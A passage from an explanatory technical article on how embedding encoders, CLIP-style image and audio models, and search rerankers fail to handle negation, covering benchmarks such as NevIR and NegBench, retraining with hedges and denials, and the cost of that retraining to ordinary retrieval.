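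Frias's exact figures are uncertain. The study has one author and only ten pairs per cell, and most results for individual encoders within a column could be due to chance. A single language model generated the texts, which are mostly short instructions about software or medicine, and one annotator labelled them.

### Why the practical problem remains

The texts a program handles in daily use aren't selected for equal word overlap. Some denials share most of their words with the original statement, and some agreements share few. For a typical encoder in Frias's test, the best cutoff for similarly worded texts differed by about 0.26 from the best cutoff for differently worded ones, and the program isn't told which cutoff a given pair needs.

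Frias tried five cutoffs taken from real software or its suppliers' advice and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of same-meaning pairs accepted and the share of opposite pairs rejected. Accepting every pair would score 0.5. Across all encoders, tasks and cutoffs, the median was 0.525 and the best result was 0.70. Frias also audited a similarity check in a deployed system and found that it missed changes of meaning.

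Three possible repairs did little better on new data. Frias tested them on texts written within the project and on another set written separately, in a session without access to the first. Chance is 0.5 throughout:

| Repair | Project's own texts | Separately written texts |
|---|---|---|
| A better encoder with the same type of cutoff | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| A rule that combines cosine similarity with the Jaccard index | 0.750 | 0.533 |
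| An NLI model that reads both texts | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The combined rule did not work on the second set, although Frias had predicted that it would. Wording and meaning were related differently there, and some faithful rewrites shared up to 79% of their words with the original, compared with at most 50% in the first set. The rule seems the most logical, since it corrects for overlap directly, and a team that tested it only on its own sentences would have thought the problem largely solved.

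The NLI model may have succeeded on LexFlip but failed on Frias's set because the two tests make different comparisons. LexFlip compares edited clauses with identical ones, whereas Frias compared changed instructions with faithful rewrites, which may also lower an NLI score. Frias's set also has only 40 pairs, so the true value could plausibly lie between 0.36 and 0.71.

Xin and Abouelseoud had more success with a second model that reads the new question and the cached answer together. To limit the delay, it checks only matches with mid-range similarity scores. If this model never made a mistake, the share of requests answered from the cache could rise by 20 to 28 percentage points at the same error rate. A ready-made model gained at most about three points on chat questions and made the results worse on search queries. After training on examples from each dataset, it beat a fixed cutoff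 at all 18 settings tested. But on customer-support messages from several years, the share of correct matches changed over time, and the training did more harm than good.

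## Searching with negated queries, and retraining encoders to handle them

A search engine ranks documents, so negation can cause errors even without a similarity cutoff. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) gives the example of a Google search about what to do after a seizure. Google displayed a list that included holding the person down and putting something in their mouth. The list came from a University of Utah page about what not to do.

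### One pair of passages, two queries

NevIR contains 2,556 pairs of passages that differ in a negation. The passages come from CondaQA, whose annotators had already edited the negations in Wikipedia passages. Workers then wrote a query for each passage. In one item, both passages say that steel replaced nickel in cheap coins, but they disagree about where:

| How the passage ends | Query that it answers |
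|---|---|
| "except in the United States and Canada" | What countries did not replace nickel with iron alloys in the 20th century? |
| "throughout the United States, Canada, and elsewhere in the Americas" | What countries replaced nickel with iron alloys in the 20th century? |

The workers could not use any word that appeared in only one of the two passages, so a program gains little by matching words.

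A model gets a pair right only if it ranks the correct passage first for both queries. Random ranking has a 50% chance on each query, so it gets 25% of pairs right. A model that ignores the negation ranks the same passage first both times, so it gets one query right and the other wrong, scoring 50% on single queries and 0% on pairs. A pair score below 25% therefore suggests that a model's ranking hardly changes when the query is negated.

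### Reading the texts separately or together

Most encoders embed the query and the passage separately, as one vector each, while ColBERT keeps a vector for every token. A cross-encoder processes the query and the passage together and scores the passage's relevance. It can therefore connect a "not" in one text with a word in the other, but it has to run again for every passage.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test and got nearly the same scores for the original models. They also added newer ones, including chat models that receive both passages and put them in order. These are the lowest and highest shares of pairs that each type got right, in percent:

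| Type | Models from the 2023 study | Models added in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | 2 | |
| One vector per text | 7–11 | 7–39 |
| One vector per token (ColBERT) | 13–20 | |
| Cross-encoders | 22–51 | 32–65 |
| Chat models | | 11–77 |

Reading the texts together clearly helps, but other factors matter too. GritLM, the best of the single-vector encoders, beat several cross-encoders. The best chat model was OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers.

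Small chat models' scores may depend heavily on the prompt. A small Llama 3.1 model got 30% of pairs right when van den Elsen and colleagues asked it for a ranked list. The similar Llama 3 8B got 74% right when Truong and colleagues asked it which of two documents was more relevant.

People scored 100%, but only three took part, and they judged ten pairs each. GPT-4o and o3-mini made some of their mistakes on harder items, such as one that required knowing whether an informal exhibition counts as officially organised.

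In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent encoders on about 63,000 pairs of documents, each made up of an original and a copy in which a language model had reversed one claim. When the edit changed less than 2% of the text, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original above the edited version 58% of the time. BM25, a method based on word counts, did so 84% of the time, and the researchers conclude that BM25 separates the two versions better. But the queries were the benchmark's general topics and did not specify which version to find. BM25 can't recognise a reversed claim, so it may have scored the originals higher because the edits removed words that matched the query.

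### Pictures and sounds

Other models match text with images. CLIP, the best known, has one encoder for images and another for text, trained so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested such models on NegBench, a collection of 79,000 examples. Kuan and Lee (2026), in *The Sound of Absence*, built a similar test for models that match text with sound.

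Both tests include questions with four possible captions, so guessing would score 25%. Accuracy depended on whether the right caption said what was present or what was absent (in percent):

| Right caption | CLIP, on one set of pictures | Eight sound models, on one set of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Says what is present | 82 | 67–85 |
| Says what is absent | 3 | 0.2–1.1 |

The scores in the last row are so low because the right caption names something that isn't in the picture. For a picture of a dog, the right caption might be "This image does not include a cat" and a wrong one "This image does not include a dog". A model that only matches nouns with the picture will choose the wrong one.

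Negation also made searching for pictures harder. On one collection, CLIP put the right picture among its top five results for 54.8% of ordinary captions, but only 48.0% when the caption also mentioned something absent. Alhamoud and colleagues then trained CLIP on about 30 million captions with negations, which raised its score on the negated searches to 57.8%. Training on the same pictures with their original captions also raised that score, to 54.5%, so most of the gain had little to do with negation. The multiple-choice results are better evidence that the new captions helped. Accuracy rose from 39.2% to 47.3% with the negated captions and fell to 34.7% with the original ones.

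Kuan and Lee also measured how far a negation moves a text's embedding. They wrote 1,000 sets of descriptions that mention two sounds and either include or exclude a third. Changing "with" to "with no" moved the embedding only 30% as far as replacing one of the sounds did. By their measure, a description was as close to its opposite as to a paraphrase. That comparison may exaggerate the problem, because the opposite probably shares more words with the description than the paraphrase does.

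Another test with recordings avoids this difficulty. The recordings in each pair differed only in whether they contained the third sound or a harmless substitute. When the description included the sound, the models gave the recording that contained it a similarity score 0.072 higher on average. When the description excluded the sound, that recording still scored 0.018 higher. The "no" reduced the gap by about three quarters but did not reverse it.

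### Is the fault in the embedding or the score?

The consistent "not" direction that *Similarity Is Not Logic* found in CLIP's embeddings has little effect on search results. The researchers searched a collection of photographs for "a X" and "no X", where X is an object. The two searches ranked the photographs in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.94. In the "no X" searches, a photograph without the object outscored one with it in only about 11% of comparisons.

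To find out why, they split the embedding of a text such as "no dog" into two parts. One part, t_span, points in the same direction as the embedding of "a dog". The other, t_⊥, is everything left over, including any effect of "no". If v is the embedding of a photograph, the score is

$$s = v \cdot t_{\text{span}} + \lambda \, (v \cdot t_{\perp})$$

Ordinary similarity uses a λ of 1, which lets the first part dominate, so photographs of dogs score highly. Giving the leftover part much more weight raised accuracy from 12% to about 66%. The researchers therefore attribute the failure mainly to how the score combines the evidence.

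This explanation is only partly convincing. An accuracy of 66% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so the embedding contains fairly weak information about "no". For queries such as "neither umbrella nor person", the embedding itself is the problem, because the leftover part favoured the wrong photographs and giving it more weight could not help.

The researchers use a language model to split the query into the things it includes and excludes, so the encoder doesn't have to interpret "no". CLIP estimates the probability p that each thing is in the picture, and the program uses 1 − p for anything the query excludes. This raised CLIP's accuracy on NegBench's multiple-choice questions from 39.3% to 60.3% and left ordinary search almost unchanged. But it raised the success rate for searches with negated captions only from 48.0% to 50.8%, a smaller gain than training on negated captions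 produced. Kuan and Lee tried a similar idea with sound, subtracting a fifth of the excluded sound's embedding from the query's, but this also did little for search.

*NSFL* (2026) instead amplifies the effect of the negation on the score. If q₁ is the plain query, q₂ the negated one and d a document, the new score is

$$S_{\text{new}}(q_2, d) = 2\,S(q_2, d) - S(q_1, d)$$

This doubles the change that the negation caused, much as Yoon and colleagues' ALiT exaggerates the change in a model's logits. Suppose the plain query gives the two passages scores of 0.68 and 0.74, and the negated one gives them 0.70 and 0.72. Doubling the changes gives 0.72 and 0.70, so the first passage now ranks higher. The method raised the share of NevIR pairs ranked correctly by 19 to 25 points without retraining. But it needs a plain version of the query, which NevIR supplies and a search engine would have to generate.

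### Training an encoder on hedges and denials

Truong and colleagues retrained the encoder itself. Their starting point was MPNet, the encoder from the global warming example. They wanted it to separate a statement from its denial while keeping it close to a hedged version, one that expresses uncertainty. GPT-3.5 wrote the training sentences, for example:

| Role | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Anchor | A yellow and black plane is flying in the clouds and blue sky. |
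| Positive (hedge) | A yellow and black plane is reportedly flying in the clouds and blue sky. |
| Negative (denial) | The yellow plane is not flying in the clouds and blue sky. |

Each of about 31,000 anchors had two hedges and four denials, and combining each anchor with every pairing of its hedges and denials gave 248,000 triples. The denials used different kinds of negation. One of them was "The yellow plane is grounded".

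The training uses a contrastive loss, which falls when the anchor moves closer to the positive sentence or further from the negative ones. For an anchor q, a positive p⁺ and negatives p⁻, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\,p^+)}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\,p^+)} + \sum e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,\,p^-)}}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity. With one negative, similarities of 0.8 for the hedge and 0.9 for the denial give a loss of 0.74. If training changes them to 0.9 and 0.4, the loss falls to 0.47.

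The new encoder, HedgeMPNet, did much better on negation. Its average on MTEB, a collection of 56 general tests, fell only slightly, but this average conceals a large loss in search:

| Test | MPNet | HedgeMPNet |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| Average of four negation tests | 32.1 | 54.2 |
| MTEB, average | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| MTEB, classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| MTEB, search | 43.1 | 35.8 |

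Truong and colleagues call the general performance competitive, which is fair for the average score. But the search score fell by 17%, and search is one of the main uses of such encoders.

### The cost to ordinary search

Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback directly in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*. They trained two copies of each of four encoders, one on 100,000 ordinary examples of questions and passages, and the other on those plus about 24,000 examples with near-misses. The near-misses were sentences that differed from the original in a negation, a spatial relation, or the order or pairing of words.

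They then tested both copies on NanoBEIR, a set of search tests that neither had trained on. The score, nDCG@10, is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results, with a maximum of 1:

| Encoder | Ordinary training | With near-misses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-Small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
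| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

The near-miss training turned the best encoder into the worst, but it clearly lowered the similarity scores for negations and spatial changes. The improvement for word order and pairing was less clear.

Ralev and colleagues blame the use of a single vector and cosine similarity. For search to work, a text about two things has to be close to other texts about either of them. According to the geometric argument they adapt from earlier work on images, the best place for its embedding is then roughly the sum of the two parts, rescaled to length 1:

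$$e(x_1 x_2) \approx \frac{e(x_1) + e(x_2)}{\lVert e(x_1) + e(x_2) \rVert}$$

Adding word vectors gives the same result in any order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same embedding. Training can push them apart, but the encoder then has less room to keep texts on the same topic close together.

### Why the two results differ

The studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. Truong and colleagues emphasise an average over many tasks, while Ralev and colleagues report only search, but both found a loss on search. HedgeMPNet's loss was 17%, between the 8–9% of the smaller encoders and the 40% of the largest, although the tests were not the same.

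The training examples also differed. In Ralev and colleagues' near-miss examples, the positive sentence was a copy of the anchor and so already as similar to it as possible, which meant the encoder could learn only to push other texts away. Training with Truong and colleagues' hedges also taught the encoder that some small changes should barely move the embedding. The hedges seem to have helped a little. On a smaller selection of search tests, MPNet scored 48.5 before training, 30.9 after training without the hedges and 34.6 after training with them.

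The single-vector explanation is plausible but incomplete, because other kinds of model also lose accuracy in search after such training. Van den Elsen and colleagues trained MonoT5, a cross-encoder, on NevIR. It then ranked 71.3% of the pairs correctly, but scored only 0.16 on MS MARCO, an ordinary search test whose score is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. When they used performance on both tests to decide when to stop training, MonoT5 scored 71.6% on NevIR and 0.30 on MS MARCO, so at least part of the loss was avoidable.

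In a more extreme example from *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a decision-tree ranker on pairs from NevIR alone. It chose the right passage of a pair slightly more often than the search system it was meant to improve, but moved that passage down from an average position of 4 to 92. Adding unrelated passages to the training data, along with other changes, brought the average position back to 3.6.

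Training on too narrow a set of examples can thus harm search even in systems that don't compare embeddings. Narrow training is a less convincing explanation for Ralev and colleagues' results, since four fifths of their training examples were ordinary. Their 40% loss may partly reflect unsuitable settings for that encoder, because each training run took only about four minutes.

### Checking the top results with a second model

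Another option is to leave the encoder alone and have a second model check its best results. Bian and colleagues tested this with NevIR's queries and a combination of three ordinary search methods. A second model then scored the top 20 passages one at a time:

| Method | Right on single queries | Right on both queries |
|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 52.3% | 10.8% |
| With BGE, a cross-encoder | 69.8% | 43.4% |
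| With Qwen3-14B, a language model | 77.4% | 59.0% |

Both second models also moved the right passages up the list. Qwen3 ranked the right passage first for 59% of queries, compared with 34% for search alone.

Ties accounted for 61% of the remaining errors. Qwen3 graded each passage from 0 to 4, and for 27% of queries it gave both passages of a pair the same grade, usually a 4. The original search order then decided which passage ranked higher. Showing the model both passages together might help, but Bian and colleagues did not test this.

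The better model, Qwen3, was also much slower. On one graphics card, BGE took about six minutes to score roughly 55,500 passages, while Qwen3 took about six and a half hours for a similar task.

The type of second model matters as well. Ralev and colleagues tried MaxSim, the method ColBERT uses, which finds the closest match in the candidate text for each token of the query and averages the similarities:

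$$F(q, c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \cos(q_i, c_j)$$

Here q_i and c_j are the token vectors of the query and the candidate, and m is the number of query tokens. MaxSim improved ordinary search but gave near-misses almost perfect scores. This makes sense because every word of "the dog bit the man" has a close match in "the man bit the dog", and an extra "not" in the candidate doesn't lower the score if no query token matches it. A small transformer that took the whole grid of token similarities as input was much better at rejecting near-misses.

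A second model can check only the passages that the first search finds. This was rarely a problem in Bian and colleagues' test, where both passages of a pair were among the top 20 results for 96% of queries. Because the first search hardly distinguishes the two passages, it tends to find both or neither.

A query such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?" is riskier, because pages about tulips could fill the top 20. *E-SENS* (2026) tries to prevent this by splitting off the excluded part of the query and lowering the score of documents that match it. This takes extra computation, and it works only if the program correctly identifies what the searcher wants to exclude.
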